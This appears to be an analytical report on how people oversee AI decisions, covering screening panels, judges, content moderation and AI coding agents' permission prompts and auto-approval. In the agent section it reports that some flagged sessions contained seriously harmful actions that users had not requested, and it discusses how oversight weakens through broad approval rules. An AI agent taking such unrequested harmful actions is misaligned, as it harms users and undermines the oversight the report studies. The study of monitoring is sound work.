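De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study of Maryland sentencing cases where human error had produced the wrong recommended sentence. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly high, but for violent offences they were more likely to go along with ones that were mistakenly low. Call workers in Allegheny, by contrast, were best at correcting scores that were mistakenly low. Each group may have been guarding against the mistake it considered worse, in which case its overrides would catch the AI's errors in only one direction.

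Overrides can also introduce unequal treatment. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on bail in Kentucky, where judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Judges in counties with larger white populations also followed the recommendations more often. Both patterns widened the racial gap in detention after the state introduced the scores. Judges may have had relevant information in some of these cases, but that would explain the pattern only if the information differed systematically by race.

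College advisers have more opportunity than judges to learn information that a computer lacks. In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) studied a programme at Georgia State University in which software flagged students at risk and advisers decided how to help. In a randomised trial with 1,037 students, the programme raised average grades and increased the graduation rate by 7%. Ten other institutions ran the same trial and found no significant benefits, so local staff and organisation may have mattered a great deal.

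The advisers logged 5,269 meetings and chose from a list of 20 kinds of help, such as correcting a timetable or suggesting career counselling. Schechtman and colleagues compared students whose records an algorithm would have treated as alike. If advisers used only those records, whether a student got a particular kind of help should be unrelated to how the student did later, unless the help itself made a difference. For five kinds of help, the two were related. The researchers estimate that about two in three of the advisers' interventions plausibly drew on information unavailable to an algorithm.

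The same connection would appear if advisers gave help at random and it worked, or if they correctly identified the students heading for trouble but the help did nothing. Schechtman and colleagues prove that observational data alone cannot establish that an adviser targeted effective help at the right people. If they tested all 20 kinds of help separately, we would expect about one to pass by chance.

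The advisers' notes strengthen the case because they mention money problems, personal circumstances and career plans, none of which a system based on grades and enrolment records would contain. An organisation could collect similar evidence by asking reviewers, each time they override the AI, to record what they knew that was missing from its data. It could then check whether overrides with a specific reason turned out better than those without one.

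Allegheny's call workers and the Georgia State advisers both had relevant information from an independent source. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment were looking at the same image as the AI, and the AI's advice did not improve their diagnoses on average. The number of overrides is therefore a poor guide to their value, and a better starting point is what relevant information the reviewer has that the AI lacks.

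### How screening panels treat the AI's flags

Breast-screening programmes keep unusually good records of disagreement. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and a panel discusses the suspicious ones to decide which women to recall for further tests. In the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, an AI acted as a third reader, and a flag from the AI alone could send a scan to the panel. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that 5,480 of the 54,991 women went to discussion and the panel recalled 1,348.

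*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar procedure used for 15,356 women in Germany. The radiologists could not see the AI's results during their first reading, but the panel could. The table puts both studies on the same scale. The figures for the German groups come from subtracting the published totals from one another.

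| Who flagged the scan | Recalls per 1,000 scans discussed | Cancers found per 1,000 discussed | Recalled women who had cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sweden** | | | |
| AI only | 46 | 10 | 22% |
| One radiologist only | 142 | 5 | 3.4% |
| Both radiologists, not AI | 572 | 14 | 2.5% |
| AI and one radiologist | 386 | 97 | 25% |
| AI and both radiologists | 826 | 282 | 34% |
| **Germany** | | | |
| AI only | 173 | 12 | 6.7% |
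| One or both radiologists, not AI | 398 | 12 | 3.1% |
| AI and at least one radiologist | 760 | 254 | 33% |

The Swedish panel recalled women flagged only by the AI about a third as often as women flagged by a single radiologist, yet it found twice as many cancers per 1,000 discussions in the AI-flagged group. When both radiologists flagged a scan and the AI did not, the panel recalled more than half of the women, and only one in 40 of them had cancer. The German panel was more willing to act on the AI alone, but it recalled those women less than half as often as women flagged only by radiologists, and it found the same number of cancers per discussion in both groups.

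These figures suggest, but do not prove, that panels demand more evidence before acting on the AI's opinion than on a colleague's. The AI's flags may be easier to sort, with many obvious false alarms and a few convincing cancers. A panel that dismissed the false alarms and recalled the rest would have a low recall rate and a high success rate without distrusting the AI.

The German study gives some support to this explanation. The AI sent many scans to the panel because of small calcium deposits. None of these scans turned out to show cancer when the deposits were the only finding and the AI rated them as less suspicious. A radiologist could learn to dismiss such flags quickly.

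Lehnen and colleagues also report that only the AI found 10 of the 115 cancers. Nine of these were invasive, all of a type that tends to grow slowly. The AI missed 13 cancers that radiologists found, including four of an aggressive type called triple-negative. Adding the AI increased the number of scans the panel discussed from 1,403 to 2,264, or 86 extra discussions for each extra cancer found.

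To find out whether panels dismiss the AI too readily, researchers need to know what happened to the women the panels did not recall. For *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) therefore used old mammograms from two NHS centres. Records covering the next 39 months showed who had developed cancer. The researchers replaced the second reader's original verdict with an AI's, and 22 readers working in pairs arbitrated the cases that needed it.

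Arbitration removed most of the AI's potential to find cancers earlier. Before arbitration, either the AI or the first reader had flagged about a third of the cancers that doctors originally found only later, between screenings or at the next one. Two human readers had flagged about 14% of them. After arbitration, the shares fell to about 8% with the AI and 6% without it.

The pairs overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer or later developed it. They also overruled it on 2,307 of the 3,124 healthy women it had flagged for recall, so they dismissed about 25 false alarms for every cancer. Of the women they dismissed against the AI's recommendation, 3.9% had cancer within the follow-up period, compared with 1.6% of all women in the study.

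Some of the 93 cancers would have been hard to find even if the readers had trusted the AI. The researchers knew the location of 84. For 36 of these, the AI had marked only the wrong place, so it had flagged the case correctly but for the wrong reason. For 24, it had marked only the cancer, and these are the clearest missed opportunities. For most of the rest, it had marked the cancer along with harmless areas that could have distracted the readers.

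For three-quarters of the 93 women, readers also had earlier mammograms, which this AI did not analyse. A mark that has looked the same for years is usually reassuring, but here that reassurance may sometimes have been wrong. The readers' decisions in this study had no consequences for patients, so they may have recalled fewer or more women than they would in a clinic.

The AI halved the number of first readings but increased arbitration. At one centre, which arbitrated only disagreements, arbitrated cases rose from 891 to 2,158. At the other, which arbitrated every proposed recall, they rose from 2,558 to 3,125. If an arbitration takes five times as long as a reading, total reading time still falls by 36% at the first centre and 44% at the second. But the extra work goes to the arbitrators, who at some centres are a different group from the first readers.

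How panels respond to the AI will matter more as it replaces human readers. ITN (2024) reports that in mid-2023 the hospital that ran ScreenTrustCAD began using the AI in place of one of the two radiologists who read each scan. When only the AI flags a scan, there is no longer a second radiologist who might have flagged it too. If the panel still recalls only one in twenty of the women flagged by the AI alone, the AI has much less influence than the radiologist it replaced.

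### Outcomes nobody sees

The main weakness of operating records is that an organisation often learns the outcome only in cases where it acted. Lehnen and colleagues counted a woman as free of cancer if the panel decided against further tests, so any cancer the panel missed was left out of the count. This made it almost certain that the procedure would reach a sensitivity of 100%, and it found 115 of 115 known cancers. AuntMinnie reported that the ScreenTrustCAD researchers planned to count cancers that appeared after the panel's decisions, once enough time had passed.

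The missing cases could change the conclusion about panels. For every 1,000 scans that only the AI flagged, the Swedish panel dismissed 954. If 3.9% of the women whose scans it dismissed developed cancer, as in the NHS study, the panel would have dismissed 37 cancers and found 10. The true number of dismissed cancers could be much lower, because the two studies used different AI systems and the NHS figure includes cancers that may not have been visible at the time.

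LungIMPACT followed its patients for long enough to identify 53 who were later diagnosed with lung cancer after the AI had marked their X-ray as abnormal and the radiologist had not. Their median time to diagnosis was 106 days, compared with 38 days for patients with lung cancer whose X-rays both had marked as abnormal. Some of the 53 could probably have had treatment sooner. But the AI and the radiologists disagreed on about 28,000 X-rays, so following up every disagreement would have meant looking again at more than 500 X-rays for each of these 53 patients.

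Waiting longer does not always show whether a decision was right. If a judge overrides a risk score and detains a defendant rated low risk, nobody can observe whether that person would have committed a crime if released. The outcome does become known when a judge releases someone rated high risk, so court records can show that a lenient override went wrong but not that a harsh one was unnecessary. A court that reviewed only its known failures would see reasons to become stricter and none to become more lenient.

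In Allegheny, the decision to open a case was recorded only for families that received a visit. The same family history could also influence both the call worker and the investigator who made that decision, so the decision was not an independent test. Hospital records, which Grimon and Mills used in their Colorado trial, avoid both problems, although they miss harm that never leads to treatment.

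When cases are assigned to reviewers almost at random, comparing strict and lenient reviewers can recover some of the missing information, but only for cases on which they would differ. The comparison provides no information about cases that every reviewer would stop. For cases that every reviewer lets through, an organisation still needs to audit a random sample.

Without such checks, a service can deteriorate while its records look stable. Naito points out that institutions respond to the errors they detect, and the number detected depends on both how many errors arrive and the share that reviewers catch. In the invented example, reviewers see 450 harmful cases a day and stop 80% of them, or 360. If harmful cases rise to 600 a day and the catch rate falls to 60%, reviewers still stop 360, but the number they miss rises from 90 to 240.

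## Records of behaviour that changed after deployment

The catch rate can fall while the number of stopped cases stays steady, so the decline may not be visible from that number alone. Even an obvious change in behaviour can be hard to interpret. If people approve more of an AI's actions than they used to, they may have become careless, or the AI may have improved.

### Permission prompts and plans

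According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for whole tasks. They evidently read some of what they are shown. But they see a plan before any work has begun and may reject it simply because they want a different design, so these rejections are not evidence that they would spot a dangerous command later.

Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic says that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules that in practice permit almost as much, such as one allowing any Python program. If these are shares of all users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks.

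Rules that approve commands automatically change the approval rate even if users check just as carefully. Suppose someone gets 100 prompts a day and rejects 3. They then write a rule covering 60 routine commands that they always approved. They now reject 3 prompts out of 40, so their approval rate drops from 97% to 92.5%. Someone who skips every prompt isn't counted in the rate.

Anthropic also used a model to look for harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those where an automated check vetted the actions. These percentages don't account for how often each kind of session gets flagged. If the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of automated ones, serious harm would occur in about 6 manual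 sessions per 10,000 and 7 automated ones. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

### Less care, or a different way of checking

In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let an AI agent run with every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the work the agent does between starting and stopping), compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

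Automatic approval may have risen because people stop checking as they come to trust the agent. Anthropic prefers the explanation that experienced users watch the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The interruptions suggest that these users have not stopped paying attention, but they are weaker evidence that anyone is paying more attention than before.

Suppose users at every level of experience interrupt 1% of turns when they approve each action and 21% when approval is automatic. If the share of sessions with automatic approval rises from 20% to 40%, and turns are spread evenly across sessions, interruptions rise from 5% to 9% of turns. This matches Anthropic's figures, even though no one in the example has become more watchful in either kind of session.

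Interruptions also have to make up for the rejections that automatic approval removes. If a user has an independent 3% chance of rejecting each prompt, 26% of turns with ten prompts will contain at least one rejection, compared with 9% of turns with three prompts. Moving to automatic approval could therefore reduce total intervention even while interruptions become more common.

Users sometimes interrupt an agent that has made no mistake. Anthropic used its own model to classify 500,000 interruptions. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. Some users had enough help to continue on their own. An interruption may also come too late to stop an action. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public API are irreversible. At that rate, an agent that took 500 actions would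 take an average of four irreversible ones.

Another weakness of the comparison by experience is that it compares different people. It covers users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the results on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then must have averaged about five or more a day. Many were probably professional programmers, who may have preferred automatic approval from the start. Users with many sessions also had them later on average, when newer models were available.

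Anthropic acknowledges that the product's settings could explain part of the change, because the agent asked for approval by default at that point and users needed time to find the alternative. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more intervention. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Users paying the same attention would intervene less if the agent made fewer mistakes.

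Approval rates cannot be used to distinguish between the two explanations, because a careful user and a careless one may reject the same number of prompts. Only planting dangerous commands can distinguish them, as in the experiment where 13.6% of testers stopped one. An organisation could test monitoring the same way by showing a fake dangerous action during an automatically approved session and recording how many users interrupt it in time.

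Records from the second half of 2026 will be harder to interpret. Anthropic began making its automated check the default in August, so any later rise in automatic approval reflects the company's decision as well as its users' habits.

### Ignoring repeated alerts

Clinicians usually can't write a rule to silence an alert, so if they become habituated, the share of alerts they ignore should grow. That share would also grow if they were learning which alerts were wrong.

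Suppose half of a system's alerts are false, and the share of alerts that clinicians ignore rises from 40% in January to 60% in June. In January they ignored 60% of the false alerts and 20% of the correct ones. If in June they ignore all the false alerts and still only 20% of the correct ones, they have become better at using the system, but if they ignore 60% of both kinds, they have stopped distinguishing between them. A log of accepted and ignored alerts looks the same in both cases, so someone has to check a sample of the ignored alerts to see how many were correct.

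Reviewers do not always start to neglect an AI's output after seeing it repeatedly. Penda's clinicians left fewer red alerts unresolved as the months passed, though managers were coaching them at the time. In the hospital records used by Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, radiologists also came to reject fewer of the AI's positive findings, which could mean either that they had good reason to be more confident in it or that they trusted it too much.

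### Skill when the AI is switched off

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspected growths on the screen as the camera moves. A doctor who gets used to waiting for the marks might search less well without them. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this effect in the records of four Polish centres.

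The centres introduced an AI tool in late 2021 as part of a trial that switched it on or off depending on the date. On days when it was off, doctors who had become used to the tool worked without it. The researchers compared 648 examinations from those days with 795 from the three months or so before the tool arrived. They left out each centre's first 100 examinations after its introduction, to give the doctors time to get used to the tool.

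The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations before the tool was introduced, and in 22.4% of those they did without it afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and adjusting for patients' age and sex made almost no difference.

The doctors' workload is one alternative explanation. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani pointed out that the number of examinations nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382 if those done with AI are counted. Busier doctors may have been more tired or had less time. Osmani also doubted that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose their skill in three months, and suggested they might only have changed their habits.

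Budzyń and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to the suspension of Poland's screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from the waiting list. Those patients may have differed in ways the adjustment missed. The four centres supplied 197, 198, 199 and 201 examinations in the first period, which are surprisingly similar totals for separate clinics. The totals may therefore reflect how the researchers collected the records as well as how busy the doctors were.

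Detection was also low when the AI was on. In the later period, doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, compared with 28.4% before it arrived, although the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. A heavier workload or a change in patients could have lowered detection with and without AI, as could a tool that made doctors less attentive and did not find enough adenomas itself to compensate. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination without AI did not change, which suggests that doctors mostly missed less dangerous adenomas.

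If the loss of skill is real, it also affects how to interpret randomised trials of these tools. In the later period, detection with the AI was 2.9 percentage points higher than without it, but 3.1 points lower than before the tool was introduced. A trial that alternates AI and non-AI days could therefore count as a benefit what is only a partial recovery from a loss the tool had caused.

In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may be reallocating their skill. When a tool reliably finds growths, doctors practise finding them less and may give more attention to other tasks, such as examining hidden parts of the bowel. This shift becomes unsafe if the tool fails or misleads doctors who can no longer manage without it. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend measuring performance with and without AI separately and scheduling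 regular practice with it switched off. Budzyń and colleagues replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses and that the field now needed rigorous trials.

Later evidence from Norway does not show a lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without an AI tool, then with one, then without it again. The table gives the share of examinations in which doctors found a growth, meaning an adenoma of any size in the Polish data and a polyp of at least 5 mm in the Norwegian data.

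| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors did better while they had the tool. Their detection without it, after adjustment for their patients, was about the same as at the start. The experienced doctors' results hardly changed at any stage.

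The two studies could both be right. Doctors in Poland went back and forth between days with and without AI, while those in Norway stopped using it before the final phase. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade after doctors stop using the tool. The studies also counted different things, which may matter because a decline confined to very small growths would not appear in the Norwegian figures.

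The less experienced Norwegian doctors also had about 17 months between the first and last phases to improve through ordinary practice, and that improvement could have hidden any loss of skill caused by the AI. Three of them did only 14 to 25 examinations in the last phase.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) tracked doctors for three years at a Japanese hospital that installed AI in half of its examination rooms. Adenoma detection in the rooms without AI did not decline. Like the doctors in Poland, these doctors alternated between working with and without AI, so the result is evidence against the idea that alternating always causes a decline. But three years was also long enough for them to improve for other reasons. Together, the studies do not rule out a short-term decline among doctors who use AI on some days, but they provide little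 evidence of a permanent one.

It is still unclear what happens to people who learn the job with AI from the beginning. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees taught with AI later performed better colonoscopies than trainees taught conventionally. The comparison involved only six doctors, so one or two unusually good trainees could account for the difference.

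### Applicants who expect an AI to judge them

Submitters can adapt before they have seen any decisions. In *AI assessment changes human behavior*, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) report 12 studies with 13,342 participants. They found that people describe themselves as more analytical and less intuitive when they think an AI will assess them.

In one experiment, 513 people imagined applying to a college and were told that either an AI or a person would assess how they approached a task. Those expecting an AI rated their approach as more analytical (6.00 versus 5.59 on a seven-point scale) and less intuitive (4.20 versus 4.82) than those expecting a person. Participants also thought an AI would value analytical qualities much more than a person would, and this belief statistically accounted for part of the difference.

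In another experiment, 1,138 people completed two surveys at least four days apart. Some expected a different assessor the second time, and those who switched from a person to an AI described themselves as more analytical than before. Because the same people answered both surveys, a change in who was applying cannot explain the shift. Another group, who expected no assessment in the first survey, also described themselves as less analytical than people expecting an AI did.

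The average shift in the two-stage experiment was small, about a quarter of a standard deviation, but it would still matter near a cutoff. If scores follow a bell curve and 10% of applicants would pass when they expect a person to assess them, about 15% would pass when they expect an AI to do it, even though no applicant has become more analytical.

The evidence from real applicants is weaker. The researchers advertised two jobs on the freelancing site Upwork that were identical except that one had an AI assessor and the other a human. The 278 applicants rated themselves on a scale from intuitive to analytical, averaging 4.41 for the AI-assessed job and 4.02 for the human-assessed one. But the researchers could not guarantee random assignment, and they told applicants in the question itself to convince either the AI or the recruiter. In a separate survey of 1,421 people who had taken an employer's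 game-based test, those who suspected an algorithm was judging them were slightly more likely to say they had adjusted their behaviour (a correlation of 0.12).

Models of strategic classification usually assume that people have some idea of the rule, as the parents did when they bought books to win a school place. These applicants were guessing, so they could harm their own chances if the system valued intuition. The employer would also learn less about them. The system could therefore work less well from the first day of use if the employer had tested it on applications written for human recruiters.

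*How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates’ Behavior*, published by the American Association for Physician Leadership, reports that people presented themselves as more analytical when assessed by AI alone. This shift was smaller, but did not disappear, when a human would assess them alongside the AI. The article advises employers to tell applicants what the AI measures. This would correct mistaken guesses, but it would also make it easier for applicants to give the answers the system rewards.

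Expecting an AI judge can also affect how much people produce. *When an AI Judges Your Work* (Almog, Lippman and Martin, 2026) reports an online experiment in which people did a real work task for either an AI or a human evaluator. Those with an AI evaluator produced more, but their work was of lower quality for a given quantity, whether people or a language model graded it. They also used more outside tools, including language models, but this did not appear to explain the differences in quantity or quality. If the same happened in a service where an AI screens cases before people do, reviewers would have more to read and more of it would be poor.

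### More submissions than people can check

AI can now write a plausible bug report or job application in seconds, but checking one still takes time. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, used to pay people who reported security flaws in it. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, said that more than 15% of reports had once described real flaws, but that fewer than 5% did in 2025, as convincing but wrong AI-written reports became common. The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026.

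The developers had to read about seven reports to find one real flaw when 15% of reports were real, and 20 when only 5% were. But these percentages alone do not measure how much the work grew. The share could have fallen because the number of reports tripled while the number of real flaws stayed the same, or because the number of reports stayed the same and people found only a third as many real flaws. In the second case the developers' workload would not have grown, although they would have found the work less rewarding. An organisation needs the counts of real and false reports to tell these cases apart.

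Attributing a surge to AI is also difficult. The rise in NeurIPS submissions, for example, could also come from new researchers and resubmitted papers. A well-edited human report can look AI-written. Comparing how much each submitter sends before and after they start using AI would be better evidence than the total, though people who adopt AI may already have been planning to submit more.

Ending a payment for reports discourages careless ones, but it also gives skilled researchers less reason to look for flaws. An organisation can instead make submission take more effort, and field experiments in hiring show how much this can reduce the number of applications. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) advertised three technology jobs in the United States and randomly assigned more than 3,000 applicants to different next steps.

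| Next step | Approximate share who continued |
|---|---|
| No interview | 85% |
| Live online interview | 68% |
| Recorded answers, with no interviewer present | 40% |

The recorded format cut the number of applicants who continued by more than half. It deterred some of the best-qualified applicants, and more women than men. The recorded groups included both applicants to be assessed by people and applicants to be assessed by an AI, so these effects came from the format rather than AI assessment. A separate survey experiment suggested that applicants expected more competition in recorded interviews and thought the process was less fair.

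An AI interview can deter even more people. *Better Together: Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (2025) reports that 75% of candidates dropped out when an employer required a 30- to 40-minute AI interview at the application stage. Candidates who completed the interview were more likely to report a new job later, even if they had failed it. They probably differed from the others to begin with, for instance by being more serious about finding work. An employer that compared applicants before and after adding such an interview could mistake a change in who applies for a change in how people apply.

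Deterring submissions can greatly reduce reviewers' workload, but it can also turn away many people with harmless cases. Suppose the invented system adds a step that deters half of the people with harmless cases but only a tenth of those with harmful ones. If the AI refers the same share of each kind as before, referrals fall from 2,000 to 1,180 a day and utilisation from 83% to 49%. Cases would wait much less, and reviewers could spend longer on each one. But 4,750 people with harmless cases would give up each day, and they would not appear in the record of wrongly stopped cases because no one had stopped them.

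### Separating adaptation from other changes

An organisation that keeps old models and old cases can separate the effect of an update from the effect of a change in the cases. Suppose the AI referred 90% of harmful cases in January and 85% in June, after an update. The organisation runs January's model in shadow mode on June's cases and finds that it would have referred only 80% of the harmful ones. June's harmful cases were therefore harder for the old model to detect, which lowered the rate by 10 percentage points, and the update recovered 5 of those points. The organisation has to find the harmful cases by auditing a sample independently of either model, or it will miss the ones that both models let through.

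The 10-point fall could still come from new submitters instead of adaptation by existing ones. Suppose 60% of June's harmful cases came from people who had also sent harmful cases in January, and the old model would have referred 88% of those cases. Suppose it would have referred 68% of the other 40%, which came from new submitters. The overall rate would then be 80%, even though existing submitters' cases had become only slightly harder to detect. This comparison leaves out people who gave up after the system stopped them, and some of the apparently new submitters may be the same people using new accounts.

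An organisation can test whether its reviewers' behaviour has changed by preparing two equally difficult sets of old cases whose correct answers are known, with the AI's original advice attached. Each reviewer gets one set in January and the other in June, in random order. The model and the tasks are then the same on average in both months, and comparing each person with their own earlier results removes the effect of staff turnover. If reviewers catch fewer of the AI's errors in June, their behaviour has changed, but the test would not show whether they trust the AI too much, have lost skill or are working under a heavier load.

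A comparison group that works without the AI over the same period helps separate the AI's effects from those of other changes. Penda had such a group, so a change of season or patients could not by itself explain the fall in red alerts among clinicians with the tool. In the Polish colonoscopy centres, all the doctors began using the AI within about three weeks of one another, just before the workload changed. Data from doctors at a similar centre without AI, facing the same influx of patients from the waiting list, could have shown how much detection would have fallen anyway.

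## Audits, incident reports and interviews

A log can show that a post waited twelve days for a decision, but not that it waited because the company worried more about removing it wrongly than about leaving it up. Auditors can ask the company for such reasons. Interviewers can ask reviewers how they work and what gets in their way. Incident reports sometimes describe failures that the system never recorded.

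Audits, incident reports and interviews are poor guides to how common a problem is. Auditors usually look where someone has already complained, and people report only the incidents they notice. Interviewees may remember their own habits as better than they were.

### Extra review for selected accounts

In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal published internal documents about cross-check, a Meta programme that gives some posts extra human review before the company removes them. Meta then asked for advice from the Oversight Board, a body it had set up to review its content decisions. The Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta's cross-check program*, published in December 2022, describes two ways for a post to enter the programme.

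One kind of extra review at Meta depends on who posted the content. Meta keeps lists of accounts, including those of politicians, news publishers, celebrities and advertisers. When its ordinary checks find a violation in a post from a listed account, the post stays up while a regional team reviews it. If that team also finds a violation, a more specialised team reviews the post and may pass it to subject experts and then to senior executives. A post can have up to five reviews, and it stays up for good as soon as one of the extra reviewers finds no violation.

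This extends the rule that stops a case only if both readers object. If each extra reviewer independently recognised 80% of harmful posts, as in the invented example, two extra reviews would remove 64% of them and four would remove 41%. Meta's later reviewers have more expertise, so the real shares may be higher, but adding a reviewer who must also agree can never increase the number of harmful posts removed.

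Meta aimed to finish the regional team's review within 12 to 120 hours, depending on severity. The average time to a final decision was more than five days. The average was about 12 days for posts from the United States and 17 for those from Afghanistan and Syria, and one post waited 222 days. According to Meta, the posts that waited longest were less severe. But Meta also said that most views come soon after a post goes up, which means many decisions must have come after most of the audience had seen the post.

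About 0.01% of the posts that Meta's checks marked for action went through cross-check to reviewers who could apply special exceptions. At 100 million attempted actions a day, that is about 10,000 posts daily. If each review took five days, about 50,000 of these posts would be live at any moment.

The best-known case involved the Brazilian footballer Neymar, who posted intimate images of another person without their consent. According to an internal review reported by the Guardian, people viewed the video 56 million times before Meta removed it more than a day later. Meta attributed the delay to a backlog. The case is famous because it was extreme, so it doesn't represent the typical post. Still, the wait appears to have been much shorter than the five-day average, so average delay can be a poor measure of harm.

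The audit also found reasons for the delays. Meta told the Oversight Board that it would rather leave up violating posts from listed accounts than remove their legitimate ones, because of the "perception of censorship". When deciding which accounts to list, it considered how senior an executive would have to deal with a mistake. Queue records would not contain either fact, and without them an outsider might have attributed the delays to understaffing alone.

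### Backlogs that harm both sides

In 2021, Meta added a second way into cross-check, open to posts from any account. An algorithm selects posts that Meta may be about to remove by mistake, based partly on how many people are likely to see them and how sensitive the topic is. The regional teams have to review posts from listed accounts first. If nobody reaches one of the other posts within two to four days, Meta carries out its original decision without further review.

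When reviewers reached these posts, they reversed about 70% of the original decisions between March and May 2022. Harmful posts from listed accounts therefore stayed online, and many harmless posts from everyone else were probably removed, because of the same shortage of reviewers. The posts that reviewers didn't reach in time had lower priority, so fewer than 70% of them may have been harmless, but the Oversight Board thought the number of harmless posts was highly likely to be significant.

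Meta used this reversal rate to judge whether cross-check worked. The rate for listed accounts ranged from 30% to 90% in different periods. A reversal could mean that the first decision was wrong, or that a later reviewer applied an exception for newsworthy posts that ordinary reviewers can't use. Meta gave the Board no evidence that it tracked whether cross-check decisions were more accurate than ordinary ones. It could test this by asking independent reviewers to re-decide a sample of posts from both processes without knowing who posted them.

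The Board depended on Meta for its figures. Meta answered 58 of the Board's 74 questions fully, 11 partly and five not at all.

### What Meta agreed to change

The Oversight Board made 32 recommendations. It asked Meta to remove or hide the most severe posts while they wait for review, and to employ enough reviewers for the posts Meta selects. It also asked Meta to stop running cross-check with a backlog, and not to clear the backlog simply by selecting fewer posts.

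Meta promised to eliminate the backlog for listed accounts, set time limits for reviews and plan for surges. It said it already removed some extremely severe posts before the extra review. In a surge, it would consider carrying out the original decision on listed accounts' posts once a time limit had passed. That would shorten the queue without adding reviewers, but any mistakes would harm the people who post.

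Meta refused to publish how many views violating posts get while they wait for review. That number is the most direct measure of the harm that delay causes, and Meta could probably calculate it from its own logs. Its reply to the recommendations contains commitments but no new waiting times, so readers can't use it to judge whether reviews became faster.

According to Meta's *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, the company consulted the Board in March 2025 about extending cross-check to more users, then invested further in a system called Dynamic Multi Review. This system requires more reviews of a post before a final decision if, for example, many people are seeing it. The extra reviews may reduce wrongful removals, but they also add to reviewers' work.

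### Moderators who pick the same report

Unpaid volunteers moderate each Reddit community. Their review queue, the modqueue, lists posts and comments that users have reported or automatic filters have caught. Bajpai and Chandrasekharan (2025), in *Think about it like you're a firefighter*, surveyed 110 moderators about how they use the queue.

Almost three-quarters (74.5%) of the moderators had at some point worked on a report at the same time as a colleague, which the researchers call a collision. Most said this happened rarely or occasionally. Those who described frequent collisions were often on large teams, and one complained that collisions wasted time when the team almost always had a backlog. Another usually discovered a collision only when trying to ban someone a colleague had already banned. Reddit has added indicators that show when other moderators are active, but this moderator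 found them too unreliable to use.

Queueing models usually assume that one reviewer handles each case. If 10% of the cases in the invented example were accidentally reviewed in full twice, the work would rise from 100 to 110 hours a day, utilisation from 83% to 92%, and the congestion factor from 5 to 11. A log that kept only the final decision would not show the extra ten hours.

*Modeling the Modqueue* (Bajpai and Chandrasekharan, 2024) describes an earlier simulation in which teams of two to ten moderators worked through a list of 100 reports that each took five units of time. Everyone saw the list in the same order and chose the first unfinished report 60% of the time and the second otherwise. When one moderator finished a report, anyone else working on it stopped and chose another.

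Ten moderators took 208 units of time to clear the list, but would have taken 50 with perfect coordination. They worked only as fast as 2.4 perfectly coordinated moderators. Increasing the team from two to ten cut the time by 35%, but would have cut it by 80% without collisions.

The researchers then let moderators see which reports their colleagues were handling. If moderators always switched to another report when they saw a colleague on one, there were no collisions and the team reached the best possible time. Moderators might overlook or ignore this information, so the researchers varied the chance that they would act on it. Each 20-percentage-point increase in that chance cut the time by about 11% on average. Giving each moderator the list in a different random order cut the time by 54% and didn't depend on anyone noticing what colleagues were doing. However, a random order could leave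 urgent reports near the bottom of everyone's list.

The simulation probably exaggerates the problem. Its moderators all work at once without breaks, no new reports arrive, and nobody looks past the second report. In practice, one moderator had recruited a team across different time zones, and others start from the opposite end of the queue to avoid overlapping with colleagues. The researchers present the simulation as a way to explore the process, not as an estimate of what happens on Reddit.

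Meta uses separate queues, which also prevent two reviewers from working on the same report, but in the invented example they raised the average wait from 18 seconds to 15 minutes. Locking a report while someone has it open would prevent duplicate work without splitting the shared queue.

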